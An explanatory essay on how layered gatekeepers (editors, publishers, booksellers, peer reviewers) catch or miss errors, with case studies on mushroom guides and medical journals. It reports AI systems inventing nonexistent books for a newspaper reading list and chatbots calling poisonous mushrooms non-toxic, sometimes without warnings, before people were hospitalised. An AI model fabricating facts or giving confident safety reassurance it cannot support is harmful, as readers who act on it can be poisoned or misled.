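# What is lost when one AI model replaces publishers, editors, booksellers and librarians

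## How information passed from author to reader, and why several checks can beat one

A factual claim in print usually passed through an author, an editor, a publisher, a distributor or bookseller, and often a librarian before it reached a reader. Each of them could stop the claim, change it or ask where it came from. An AI model is a program trained on large amounts of text that composes its replies as people ask questions. Each answer comes from one company's system, and no editor has seen it before the reader does.

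Media scholars call a person or institution a gatekeeper if it decides whether information passes on towards the reader, and in what form. The older arrangement had many gatekeepers, with different employers, skills and blind spots. How well they protected readers depended on what each of them did and whether their mistakes had separate causes.

### Two routes to a reader

One wrong figure in a guide to canning vegetables at home, such as too short a heating time for green beans, can leave the bacterium that causes botulism alive in a sealed jar. The acquiring editor at a publishing house decides whether to buy the guide's manuscript, and can ask who the author is and where the heating times come from. An editor with doubts can pay a food scientist to read the draft, much as a scientific journal sends papers to outside reviewers. A copy editor then reads it line by line, mainly for grammar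 and consistency, and may notice that page 40 gives twenty minutes where page 90 gives forty. A lawyer may look for claims that could lead to a lawsuit. None of them normally repeats the author's tests, and the publisher relies on the author for most of the facts.

After the guide is printed, a bookshop's buyer can decline to stock it, a reviewer can warn people against it, and a librarian can leave it out of the collection or point readers to a better guide. If someone finds the error late, the publisher can issue a correction, recall copies or fix the next edition. An injured reader can see from the name on the spine whom to hold responsible. The whole process commonly takes a year or more.

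A news story makes a similar journey in hours. In *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950, reprinted 1964), David Manning White described the route for a story about a US Senate hearing on federal aid to education. Reporters at the hearing, from single newspapers and from press associations (agencies that wire stories to many papers), first decide whether anything is worth reporting. A rewrite man recasts the copy, a bureau chief passes it or drops it, and other agency editors choose what to send to the papers in each state. At a small-city newspaper, the wire editor chooses from what arrives, trims it and writes the headline. Any of these people can stop the story. White thought the wire editor was in many respects the most important of them, because rejecting a story at that desk undoes the work of everyone who handled it earlier.

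### Lewin's kitchens and "Mr. Gates"

The idea of the gatekeeper came from research on food. In May and June 1942, interviewers working for the psychologist Kurt Lewin asked 107 housewives in a midwestern American town why their families ate what they ate. In *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change*, Lewin (1943) reasoned that a family eats most of what is on the table, so he needed to explain how food gets there. It moves step by step through channels such as the shop, the garden and home canning, and somebody controls entry to each one. In these families the wife controlled every channel except the garden, so anyone who wanted to change the family's diet had to understand how she thought.

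Lewin observed that a high price tends to discourage a housewife from buying a piece of meat, but once she has paid, the same price makes her determined to see it eaten. An editor who has paid a large advance is in a similar position when doubts about the manuscript arise late.

Lewin later applied the idea to news, and White tested it on a wire editor he called "Mr. Gates". Mr. Gates was in his mid-40s, had about 25 years in journalism, and worked on a midwestern morning paper with a circulation of around 30,000. For one week in February 1949 he kept every piece of wire copy he rejected, and at one o'clock each morning he wrote on each piece why he had turned it down. About 12,400 column inches of news reached him that week, and he printed 1,297, roughly a tenth.

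Some of his notes were openly personal. He marked one story "He's too Red" and another "Never use this", because it concerned the Townsend Plan, a pension scheme he had a low opinion of. One evening, three agencies sent him versions of a cardinal's complaint about their trial coverage. He rejected all three, two of them as propaganda. When asked about his prejudices, he listed President Truman's economics, daylight saving time and warm beer, and added that he did not do much to help "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome". White concluded that the selection of news was "highly subjective".

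The same tallies can also be read less dramatically. Reese and Ballinger (2001), in *The Roots of a Sociology of News*, point out that few of the reasons were blatantly subjective. Lack of space accounted for 640 notes, and waiting for more information for 172. Of the 1,333 reasons in White's table, "B.S." and "propaganda" together make up 34. Reese and Ballinger also report a confession by White. On a copy desk in 1947, he had been shortening the columns of a conservative writer he disliked, until the managing editor noticed and asked why. White said he was sparing the readers' feelings, and the managing editor accepted this thin excuse.

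Hardly any note in the table records a doubt about whether a story was true, and for accuracy that matters more than the prejudice the table shows. When two agencies covered the same event, Mr. Gates wrote that he had used the better story, the shorter one, or the one with the more interesting opening. He was selecting stories, and if anyone had verified them, it was probably someone who handled them before they reached him.

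Later researchers looked less at the lone editor and more at routines, employers and whole chains of gates. Seuri and Ikäheimo (2022) trace this shift in *Gatekeeping in the digital age* and count editing, timing, withholding and repetition as gatekeeping, along with the choice of what to let in or keep out. Voinea (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Gatekeeping in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, extends the theory to AI and argues that control over what gets through moves to the people who design and configure the system. This claim is theoretical and based on a literature review, but it fits the case of a single company answering questions directly.

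### What can go wrong at a gate

Gatekeepers can pass false information that can harm people who act on it, such as the short heating time. They can also pass hazardous information, which is true but could help someone do serious harm, such as a working method for making a nerve agent. And they can over-block, withholding something harmless or useful, as when an editor turns down a sound canning guide for fear of lawsuits.

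The remedies work against each other. Fact-checking does not stop a nerve agent recipe from being published, and a copy editor who corrected its quantities would make it more dangerous. Stricter refusal blocks more of these recipes, but it also blocks more canning guides.

Between them, the people on the two routes did eight things for the reader, some of them without meaning to:

- Selection: choosing which claims go forward at all.
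- Verification: testing a claim against evidence or expert knowledge.
- Delay: leaving time in which somebody may spot a mistake or think better of a plan.
- Effort required of the reader: the trip, the cost and the reading between a question and its answer.
- Referral to a better source: sending the reader to a more suitable book or person.
- A named responsible party: someone to complain to, or to sue.
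- Public correction: announcing an error where people who saw it can find out.
- A choice of sources: other books, papers and libraries to compare.

Delay and effort gave some protection, but they were mostly side effects of paper and distance. Libraries, for example, did not set their opening hours as a safety measure. People can therefore easily remove this protection without noticing that it was there.

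### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Nuclear engineers use several different barriers so that no single failure leads to harm, an approach they call defence in depth. The International Atomic Energy Agency describes it as "consecutive and independent levels of protection", all of which would have to fail before people or the environment came to harm. The agency's *Safety Fundamentals* (2006) treats the independent effectiveness of each level as necessary, but the textbook *Nuclear Safety* calls full independence an objective that is not possible in some conceivable accidents.

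The best-known picture of such a system comes from the psychologist James Reason, whose *Human error* (2000) compares each layer of defence to a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no damage. Harm comes when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

Reason gives two sources for the holes. Active failures are slips and rule-breaking by the people doing the work. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, such as understaffing or unworkable procedures, and can cause no harm for years. When a copy editor given two days to read 400 pages overlooks the wrong heating time, her oversight is an active failure and the deadline her manager set is a latent condition. Reason argues that managers can find and fix latent conditions before anything goes wrong, but can seldom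 foresee a particular slip.

*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) traces the development of Reason's Swiss cheese model over about ten years, with direct influence from his colleague John Wreathall. Some critics find the model too simple and too static. *Hot cheese*, which proposes a replacement, repeats this complaint but grants that the metaphor is clear and memorable. The model has a more specific problem when applied to a chain of editors, because it shows the slices as separate when a single decision upstream can put the same hole in all of them.

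### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose three people check a text in turn and each misses 40% of the errors. If their misses are independent, meaning that when one person misses an error the next is no more likely to miss it, then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the errors get past all three. That is fewer than would get past a single good checker who misses 10%.

Now suppose that half of each checker's misses have a shared cause, perhaps because all three look up heating times in the same faulty handbook. All three then miss the same 20% of errors. The other misses, 20% for each checker, combine as before, so the total is about 0.2 + 0.2³ = 0.208, or 20.8%. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes several layers fail together. The table extends this example to other numbers of checkers.

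| Checkers in the chain | Errors that pass if misses are independent | Errors that pass if half of each checker's misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 24% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 20.8% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 20.0% |

Two independent checkers catch more errors than five who work from the same handbook. When checkers miss errors for the same reason, adding more of them barely helps. Having one AI model check another also barely helps if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

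Human gatekeepers in news were less independent than their number suggests. Whitney and Becker (1982), in *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers*, gave 46 newspaper and television editors in Ohio two stacks of 98 mock wire stories and asked them to choose 21 from each. One stack held equal numbers of stories from seven categories, and the other copied the uneven mix that Mr. Gates had received in a repeat of White's study. Political stories made up 9.7% of the editors' choices when they were 14.3% of the stack, and 21.7% when they were 21.4%. In the uneven stack, a category's share of the stories and its share of the editors' choices had a correlation of 0.71.

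The editors' choices from the even stack did not resemble the usual mix, so a shared sense of what counts as news does not seem to explain that match. Whitney and Becker concluded that newsrooms "uncritically accepted" the proportions the wire services sent. International news was an exception, making up about a quarter of the uneven stack but 13.4% of the choices. The experiment covered only seven topics and did not test facts, so it is indirect evidence about factual errors. But an editor who accepts the wire's mix of news may well trust its facts too.

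### A reading list that nobody read

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer printed a supplement called "Heat Index" that recommended fifteen books for the summer. Ten of the books did not exist, as CBS News reported in *"Summer reading list" with AI-generated titles of books that don't exist*, although the named authors were real. The supplement came from King Features, a Hearst-owned syndicate that sells ready-made material to newspapers. A freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI to produce the list.

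*Sun-Times in AI flap* (Capitol Fax, 2025) reports that Buscaglia said he normally checked such material but had not this time. King Features had a strict policy against AI-made content, but someone had to check the text to enforce it. *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025) found it unclear who at the syndicate was responsible for editing the text. Nobody at the Sun-Times's parent company reviewed the supplement either. Because the material came from a newspaper publisher, a spokesman told 404 Media, "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process" (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*).

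The Inquirer explained in *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) that its newsroom did not help edit the supplement, although the paper's name was on the cover of its copy. Buscaglia had put the supplement together in February, three months before it was printed, and apparently nobody looked up any of the titles in that time.

On paper this chain had at least three layers, but a layer where nobody checks the text catches no errors, so the chain was about as reliable as its one careless writer. In Reason's terms, Buscaglia's lapse was the active failure, and the papers' habit of printing syndicated inserts unread was the latent condition. Axios reported in *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) that the Sun-Times had recently cut its editorial staff by 20%. The cut probably explains little, since the company said it had not reviewed King Features inserts in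 the past.

Readers caught the error. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* reports that a book blogger posted a photograph of the list on the Monday evening, a day after the Sun-Times printed it, that one of her followers reposted it early on Tuesday, and that 404 Media had published a story by mid-morning. The Inquirer had carried the same list since the previous Thursday. Both papers then removed the supplement from their digital editions, and the Sun-Times promised that its own editors would review licensed material in future. Public correction worked quickly here, but a made-up novel is easy to expose and only wastes the time a reader spends looking for it, while a wrong heating time may not be noticed until someone falls ill.

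### Many outlets, and why withholding is different

Those readers could expose the list because they had other sources to check. One of the supposed authors, Min Jin Lee, said publicly that she had written no such book. Separate outlets protect people who use canning guides in the same way, because someone who compares three unrelated guides will probably notice if one of them halves the heating time.

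A reader who compares sources may need only one good one to expose a falsehood, but the same abundance of outlets makes hazardous information harder to contain, because any one of them can release it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten outlets each refuse a dangerous request with probability 0.9 and decide independently. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so a person who tries every outlet gets the information about 65% of the time. To keep that person out nine times in ten, each outlet would have to refuse about 99% of such requests.

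Independence therefore makes withholding less reliable, even though it improves a chain of fact-checkers. If the ten outlets follow one rule and always decide alike, they all refuse 90% of the time instead of 35%. One company that controlled every outlet could, in principle, keep a dangerous recipe from readers more reliably than ten rivals could.

Publishers could also reject good work. If each of ten publishers independently has a 90% chance of rejecting a sound but unfashionable manuscript, an author who tries all ten has about a 65% chance that at least one will accept it. With a single publisher, the chance is 10%.

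## Wild mushroom guides: publishers, booksellers and readers

A guide that describes a poisonous mushroom as edible can reach print if just one publisher accepts it. Readers then depend on the people who handle the book next, such as booksellers and librarians, to catch the error.

### A field guide and two liver transplants

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts picked and ate wild mushrooms after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which were safe. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher and lost in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, 1991).

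Two British authors wrote the book, and a British company first published it. Putnam bought copies from that company and sold them in the United States without editing them. Putnam therefore added no check on the text, much like the newspapers that printed a syndicate's summer reading list without reading it. The two readers alleged that the book misdescribed the most deadly species. The trial court ruled for Putnam before any trial, and the appeals court agreed, so no jury ever decided whether the descriptions were wrong.

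The readers argued first for strict liability, under which the maker of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes, even if the maker was careful. Judge Joseph Sneed distinguished the paper and print of a book, which may be a product, from its ideas, which are not. He reasoned that many writers would keep their ideas to themselves if they had to pay for blameless mistakes. He also refused to make an exception for how-to books on dangerous activities, because he saw no clear line between "How To Exercise Properly" and "How To Live A Good Life".

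Sneed found their comparison with aeronautical charts stronger. Several courts had treated such charts as products, and a field guide, like a chart, shows natural features to people doing something hazardous. He answered that a chart is like a compass, while the encyclopedia is like a book on how to use one. The distinction seems weak for a field guide, because the user matches a description to a mushroom much as a pilot matches a chart to the terrain. Sneed added that software that doesn't work as designed might also resemble a compass, which could matter more for an identification app than it did for the book.

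That left negligence, which requires a legal duty to take care. The court held that a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of the books it publishes, and cited several earlier cases with the same result. In one, a nursing student had tried a constipation remedy from a textbook. In another, an explosion had injured people who mixed a chemical as a metalsmithing book instructed. The mushroom hunters asked for at least a printed warning that the book might be incomplete. The court refused this too, because a publisher could not know what to warn about without checking the book, which the law did not require.

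The court did not decide whether the authors were liable, and it noted that a claim of libel, fraud or deliberate misrepresentation might have been stronger. A publisher can also take the duty on itself. A California court had allowed a claim against Good Housekeeping over a defective product because the magazine had examined it and given it a seal of approval. This exception gives publishers a reason not to test an author's claims and vouch for them, since doing so exposes them to a legal risk they would avoid by selling the book untested.

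Publishers had enjoyed similar protection for decades. *The Expanding Scope of the Tort of Negligent Misrepresentation* (Ballam, 1989) traces it to a New York case of 1921. Dow Jones had misreported a Supreme Court decision on the taxation of stock dividends, and an investor who relied on the report sold shares at a loss. The judge admitted that logic might favor the investor but ruled against him "as a matter of practical expediency", since every misled reader could otherwise sue. Ballam thought that publishers might soon lose this protection, as accountants in some states had lost theirs. *Winter* preserved it in 1991, and the Ninth Circuit applied the same rule against another reader in *Sinai v. Books* in 1993.

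These cases show that courts would not make trade publishers check their guides, so the amount of checking depended on each firm's budget and its concern for its reputation. The cases don't measure how much checking publishers did. A customer in a bookshop had no reliable way to tell whether a mycologist had read a guide before it was printed.

### Raw morels in chocolate

Rodale Books, an established publisher, released *Tales from a Forager's Kitchen*, by the Minnesota blogger Johnna Holmgren, with a recipe for raw wild mushrooms. BuzzFeed News reported that the recipe, for chocolate-dipped fungi, called for two cups of foraged mushrooms and suggested morels as one option. The mushrooms are dipped in melted chocolate and chilled, but not cooked. Michigan's health department warns that raw morels can cause nausea, vomiting and abdominal pain.

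The other doubtful recipes included a smoothie with raw elderberries and a dish of acorns not soaked to remove their bitter tannins. The experts BuzzFeed News interviewed were less worried about these. One elderberry grower said that visitors to her farm had eaten a few raw berries without trouble, though she advised heating or fermenting larger amounts.

Holmgren missed the problem with the mushrooms, and so did Rodale's editors. She told BuzzFeed News that her family had eaten raw mushrooms with no bad effects. The Takeout's *An Instagrammer's Cookbook Launch Couldn't Have Gone Any Worse* reports that she also said she was not a forager but had consulted several, who had called the recipes safe. If so, the book had passed some kind of expert check. Richard Pizarro of the Minnesota Mycological Society told BuzzFeed News that nobody should eat wild mushrooms raw, and that general rule would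 have been enough to catch the morel recipe.

MPR News' *Is a Minnesota blogger peddling a toxic cookbook?* (2018) quotes critical Amazon reviews of the book. A foraging chef mentioned "a number of mistakes", and another reader called the morel recipe "criminally bad". Neither reviewer had a role in publishing the book, but both knew the subject and could warn other people on the page where they were about to buy it.

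Rodale published *Tales from a Forager's Kitchen* on 8 May 2018, according to the online cookbook index Eat Your Books. BuzzFeed News first covered the complaints on 1 August, according to the Star Tribune, and by 10 August Rodale had withdrawn the book. The recipes were on sale for about 13 weeks, but Rodale withdrew them within nine days of the first news report. BuzzFeed News did not report that any reader had fallen ill.

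The recall was mild. In *A Note About the Publication of Tales From A Forager’s Kitchen*, Rodale Books said it was "encouraging" retailers to return their stock and offered refunds to buyers, who had to email for details. BuzzFeed News' *An Instagram Star's Cookbook Has Been Recalled By The Publisher* reported that a shop manager in Minneapolis had not yet heard from Rodale about a recall. Holmgren's Instagram posts about the book also stayed up. A recall can stop new sales, but people who already own the book, or friends who have copied out a recipe, may not hear about it.

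Holmgren's website carried a disclaimer that identifying plants was "solely up to the reader", and she advised people not to eat anything unless they were sure of the species. Neither warning would have helped with the morels, because a reader could identify them correctly, follow the recipe and still get sick.

### Guides by authors who may not exist

In 2023, foraging guides appeared on Amazon that seemed to have neither a publisher nor a human author. 404 Media's *‘Life or Death:’ AI-Generated Mushroom Foraging Books Are All Over Amazon* reports on several of the names on the covers. "Dr. Kimberly Thorpe" had published 37 books on health and nutrition in a few months, and the University of California, Davis, had no record of a graduate by that name. "Mageret Lawrence" had published 19 titles in two months.

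404 Media also ran samples through ZeroGPT, a program that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote, and got scores from 85% to 100%. Such detectors make mistakes, so the missing biographies and the pace of publication are better evidence than the scores. All this evidence is indirect, so the guides can only be called "apparently AI-written".

Before ChatGPT existed, authors could already self-publish on Amazon without an acquiring editor, an outside reader, a copy editor or a shop's buyer. The work of writing a book still limited how many bad guides reached the market. Sigrid Jakob, president of the New York Mycological Society, told 404 Media that books by people can take years to research and write. AI removed most of that work, including the time in which an author might learn about mushrooms.

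Mycological societies and other foragers then did some of the selecting themselves. The New York society advised people to "only buy books of known authors and foragers", according to Fortune (2023). The nature writer Rebecca Lexa suggested searching for an author's name outside Amazon, because even a new author leaves some trace. On the society's walks, members teach people to compare specimens and check whether potassium hydroxide changes the color of a mushroom's cap.

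Experts and their editors also make mistakes. 404 Media quotes the society's secretary calling *Amanita bisporigera* the death cap, but that species is a destroying angel, and the death cap is *Amanita phalloides*. Both species can kill, so this mistake would not put anyone in more danger.

Amazon deleted three of the books after 404 Media sent it links. 404 Media did not list Thorpe's mushroom cookbook among the deletions. Public Citizen's *Mushrooming Risk* (2024), a report by an American consumer group, notes that Amazon later limited how many books one person could self-publish in a day. Amazon set the limit at three in September 2023, which still allows more than a thousand a year. That month it also began requiring authors to tell it about AI-generated text, images and translations, but it did not pass this information on to shoppers. Neither rule requires anyone who knows mushrooms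 to check the book.

404 Media did not report any poisonings caused by these guides. The experts' warnings were predictions of harm, but they were reasonable because a beginner cannot safely test a wrong description.

### What a bookseller has to know

US law gave Amazon little reason to read the guides before selling them. Los Angeles had made it a crime for a bookseller to keep an obscene book in the shop, even if the bookseller did not know what was in it. The Supreme Court struck that law down in *Smith v. California* (1959), reasoning that under it booksellers would stock only books they had inspected, leaving the public with fewer books.

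Courts apply a similar idea to defamation. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York compared CompuServe's online service to a library or newsstand. The court held that the company was not liable for statements in a newsletter it carried, because it neither knew nor had reason to know about them.

Unlike *Smith* and *Cubby*, the Florida case *Cardozo v. True* (1977) involved physical injury. A reader preparing a recipe from a cookbook ate a slice of raw dasheen, a root that is poisonous until cooked, and sued the bookseller among others. The court held that a bookseller who passes on a book without inspecting it does not guarantee the ideas in it. The Ninth Circuit cited this point in *Winter*.

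Online sellers have further protection. Summerscales and Eastburg (2011) describe a ruling that Amazon, Barnes & Noble and Books-A-Million were not liable for a print-on-demand publisher's description of a self-published book. The court relied partly on Section 230, a federal law that generally shields online services from liability for what other people post. The court also set a high standard of fault for defamation claims against booksellers.

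A distributor that can be liable only for what it knows or should know has a reason not to look too closely at the books it sells, and a reason to act when someone reports a particular book, as 404 Media did. This rule suits a trade that sells millions of titles, provided that someone else can be held responsible for each of them. That was hard with the mushroom guides, which had no separate publisher. A poisoned reader who wanted to sue "Edwin J. Smith", the name on two of the deleted books, would first have had to find out who that was.

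### Showing a photograph to an app or a chatbot

Apps that identify mushrooms from photographs had a poor record before general chatbots took up the task. In a 2023 study that the American Academy of Clinical Toxicology summarizes, apps correctly identified 30% to 44% of poisonous mushrooms. A more recent study in the journal *npj Science of Food* tested 12 identification tools on more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species, and one result identified a mushroom as an apple. The best tool was wrong almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten, according to the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times' *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*.

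The newspaper also explains that these apps rank several possible species by probability but show the user only one name. Accuracy falls further in poor light, when undergrowth covers part of the mushroom, or when the mushroom is young or has already been cleaned for cooking. The apps receive no information about smell, texture or what the mushroom was growing on.

In 2026 the software company Quesma tested general AI models on 1,040 photographs of 55 edible and poisonous species. The photographs came from a research collection whose labels experts had checked, some with DNA. Each model could give only the Latin names of its five most likely species. Even the best models mistook a poisonous species for an edible one about 12% of the time, and one small model did so more than a third of the time. Across the models, 17% of answers about the death cap and 49% of those about the deadly fool's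 funnel named an edible species.

The models could not add a warning in that test. In a second test, Quesma showed nine models 360 photographs of 19 poisonous species, asked "What mushroom is that?" and let them answer as they would in a chat. In more than 3,000 answers, Quesma found only one dangerous error without a warning, when Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash identified a brown roll-rim, which can kill, as a shiitake. Quesma also counted how often each model asked for more evidence, such as a view of the underside.

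| Model | Named the correct species | Asked for more evidence when right | Asked for more evidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 71% | 98% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 44% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 74% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34% | 51% | 87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26% | 67% | 95% |
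| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% | 31% | 96% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly identified twice as many species as GPT-6 Astra, but about one in five of its wrong answers didn't include a request for more evidence. All of GPT-6 Astra's wrong answers included one, but so did 88% of its correct answers, so the request does little to show which answers are wrong. A forager who has seen the same request with several correct answers may stop reading it.

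The two tests also show how much the warning depends on the company that builds the product. An app developer can set a model that usually warns people to return only a mushroom's name, which removes the warning for every user of that app.

Most people would do worse than the better models. In *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills*, a study of laypeople in Germany, participants identified an average of 2 out of 12 local fungi and judged edibility correctly for 36%. But this comparison overstates the models' value, because people who recognize so few mushrooms seldom cook the ones they find. An app that is right two times in three could do more harm than their ignorance if it gives them the confidence to cook what they find.

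### People who ate the mushrooms

Newspapers in China reported several poisonings in 2026 in which people had first consulted AI. Changjiang Daily's *After AI identified them as "non-toxic", family of three ate deadly mushrooms* (2026) describes a family who picked mushrooms that looked like a prized edible kind and ate them after an AI tool identified them as non-poisonous. All three fell ill. The nine-year-old son's liver failed, and he spent eight days in intensive care before recovering.

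People's Daily Health's *Family of three poisoned after AI mushroom identification* (2026) adds that a parent claimed years of experience and had used the AI as an extra precaution. In this version the tool gave no warning, which is weaker than saying "not poisonous". The headline also calls the nine-year-old boy a four-year-old girl, an error an editor could have caught by reading the first paragraph.

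The family had added a second layer of checking, but the AI judged the mushrooms by how they looked in a photograph, and the parent had also relied on appearance. A poisonous mushroom that closely resembles an edible one can fool both, so this was probably a common-cause failure. A local expert who dug up the base of the stem and took a spore print would have been a more independent check.

A man in Zhuji, in eastern China, ate wild mushrooms from near his home after an AI had called them non-toxic. Science and Technology Daily's *"Certified non-toxic by AI": man in ICU after eating wild mushrooms* (2026) reports that he developed acute kidney failure and muscle breakdown but recovered after intensive care. It also reports that a user of the chatbot Doubao was poisoned by mushrooms from a residential compound. Li Liang, a vice-president of the company behind Doubao, said that the chatbot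 had misidentified the mushrooms but had also named a highly poisonous lookalike and strongly advised against eating them if they were wild. If his account is complete, the user ate the mushrooms despite seeing a good warning.

The injuries in Wuhan and Zhuji are well documented because hospitals treated the patients. It is less certain what the AI told them, because the articles do not name the tools or reproduce the exchanges. In the Doubao case, the quotations come from the company. Public Citizen had also reported by March 2024 that people had been hospitalized after relying solely on AI to identify mushrooms.

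There is less evidence of a wider increase. *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning* (Yang, 2026) reports that French poison specialists suspect AI identification caused a jump in mushroom poisonings in autumn 2026. A good mushroom season or more foragers could also cause a jump. Many calls to poison centers have nothing to do with identification. The center in the Australian state of Victoria took more than 400 calls about mushrooms in 2025, and nearly half concerned children under five.

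A wrong identification can also do harm after the meal. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a 2026 medical review, warns that false reassurance from an app may delay a visit to the doctor. According to a doctor who treated the boy in Wuhan, vomiting and diarrhea from amatoxins, the poisons in death caps, usually begin after 6 to 12 hours and may then stop for a day or two while the liver is failing. A patient who feels better and still trusts the app may stay at home during that time.

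Every copy of Holmgren's book had the same morel recipe, so one knowledgeable reader could warn all the others. A chatbot's wrong answer may appear on only one phone, so no forager will see it and post a bad review. The company can change its model for every user at once, while Rodale could not change books that people had already taken home. But the company first has to learn about the mistake, and in these cases the news came from a hospital.

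## Medical journals: what reviewers catch and what they miss

Putnam sold its mushroom encyclopedia without checking it, and the law did not require it to. Medical journals, by contrast, send promising manuscripts to outside researchers in the same field, who look for faults before the journal decides whether to publish. Researchers have tested this practice, called peer review, by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers found.

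### From submission to print

*The Peer Review Process* (Drozdz and Ladomery, 2024) describes how journals usually review a manuscript. An editor first decides whether it suits the journal and is good enough to send out, and can reject it immediately. The editor then looks for reviewers, normally at least two, who know the field and are almost never paid. They examine the study's design, its results and whether the findings are new, and each writes a report listing major and minor problems. Screening for findings whose accuracy makes them dangerous is a separate job.

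The editor then decides. Few papers are accepted unchanged, so if a paper isn't rejected, its authors usually revise it and answer the criticisms one by one in a letter. After major revisions, the reviewers often read it again.

Richard Horton, editor of the Lancet, described to a hearing of the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, how his journal reviewed papers in 1997. LeftBrainRightBrain's *How the Lancet reviewed the 1998 Wakefield Lancet paper* (2011) reproduces the testimony. The editors met on Thursday afternoons with the reviewers' reports in front of them, and could reject a paper, seek another opinion or ask the authors for changes. Reviewers wrote comments for the authors and separate, confidential comments for the editors. Horton said they were often very polite to the authors and "somewhat less polite" in the confidential comments.

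Few of these people see anything beyond the manuscript. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out that reviewers seldom have the data or computer code behind an analysis, and would not have time to check them anyway. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that untrained reviewers in one BMJ trial spent an average of 108.5 minutes on a paper. In that time a reviewer can notice a poor choice of comparison group, but cannot discover that a patient's hospital notes contradict the table.

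### Planting errors in manuscripts

In 1998 Godlee et al. took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. They got 221 reports back. On average a reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Godlee et al. were testing whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote the paper or when they must sign their reports, and neither made a difference. Reviewers who received the paper as an ordinary request, without knowing about the experiment, performed about the same as the rest.

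The same year, Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers a fictitious manuscript with deliberate errors. According to Lippert, Callaham and Lo (2011), in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of the reviewers failed to notice that the manuscript's results did not support its conclusions.

The largest of these experiments tested 607 reviewers at the BMJ, another general medical journal. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) added nine major and five minor errors to each of three reports of randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. They sent all three papers to every reviewer over the course of the study. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They found about one in five of the minor errors.

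Schroter and colleagues also randomly assigned the reviewers to a training workshop, a self-taught course or no training. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of the nine errors and untrained ones found 2.7. The gain was no longer apparent six months later, according to a summary from ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on scientific publishing. Training did make reviewers more likely to recommend rejection.

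Some of the low scores have an innocent explanation. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* (Del Mar and Hoffmann, 2015) tells reviewers who find a fatal flaw to stop there and write only about that. A reviewer who followed this advice could give the editor the right verdict and still score one out of nine.

Stopping early can't explain all the missed errors, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no reason to stop early, yet they found fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, where the method of assigning patients favours one treatment. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

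### Does a whole journal do better than one reviewer?

A journal rarely relies on one reviewer. If a paper has nine errors and three reviewers each independently find a third of them, together they would find about 6.3 on average, roughly twice as many as one reviewer. An editor also needs only one good objection to reject a paper.

Some errors are hard for every reviewer to find. Suppose three of the nine are easy, so that each reviewer finds them 70% of the time, and the other six are hard, with a 15% chance. One reviewer still finds three errors on average, but three reviewers together find only about 5.2, and nearly all the ones they miss are hard. These figures are invented, but the pattern fits the BMJ experiment, in which reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers and did worst on errors about the context of the study.

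Reviewers may also share preferences. *Emerging trends in peer review* cites two experiments in which reviewers preferred papers with positive results to papers with negative or mixed ones, even though the methods were identical. A second reviewer with the same preference adds less than we would expect if the two judged independently.

Published papers are another test of the defence, since they have been through the entire process. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* reports that peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. Such a deficiency may be a missing detail and need not make the result wrong. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* counts published corrections, which are closer to a measure of real mistakes. Of 127 trial papers, 24 had at least one correction.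 The corrections covered 38 errors, of which six were major, meaning that they affected the study's conclusions. So at most one paper in twenty had a major error that somebody found and the journal admitted, but the number of undetected major errors is unknown.

Other researchers have tested whole journals. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon sent versions of an obviously flawed paper, with invented authors and universities, to 304 journals, and 157 accepted it. Many were "predatory" journals, which will print almost anything for a fee, but 64 of 167 open access journals outside that group also accepted it. In *Stress testing journals* (2020), Cobey, Rice and colleagues describe this sting and criticise how Bohannon chose the journals. They ran a more careful test for a different fault by sending 602 biomedical journals an article that Nature had already published. Of the 308 that replied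 within about a month, 291 rejected it and only four accepted it, all of them presumed predatory.

The reasons given for the rejections are less reassuring, because fewer than half mentioned plagiarism or another ethical problem. The other journals made the right decision without giving the right reason. A dishonest author who is told that a paper is outside a journal's scope can keep submitting it elsewhere until one journal publishes it.

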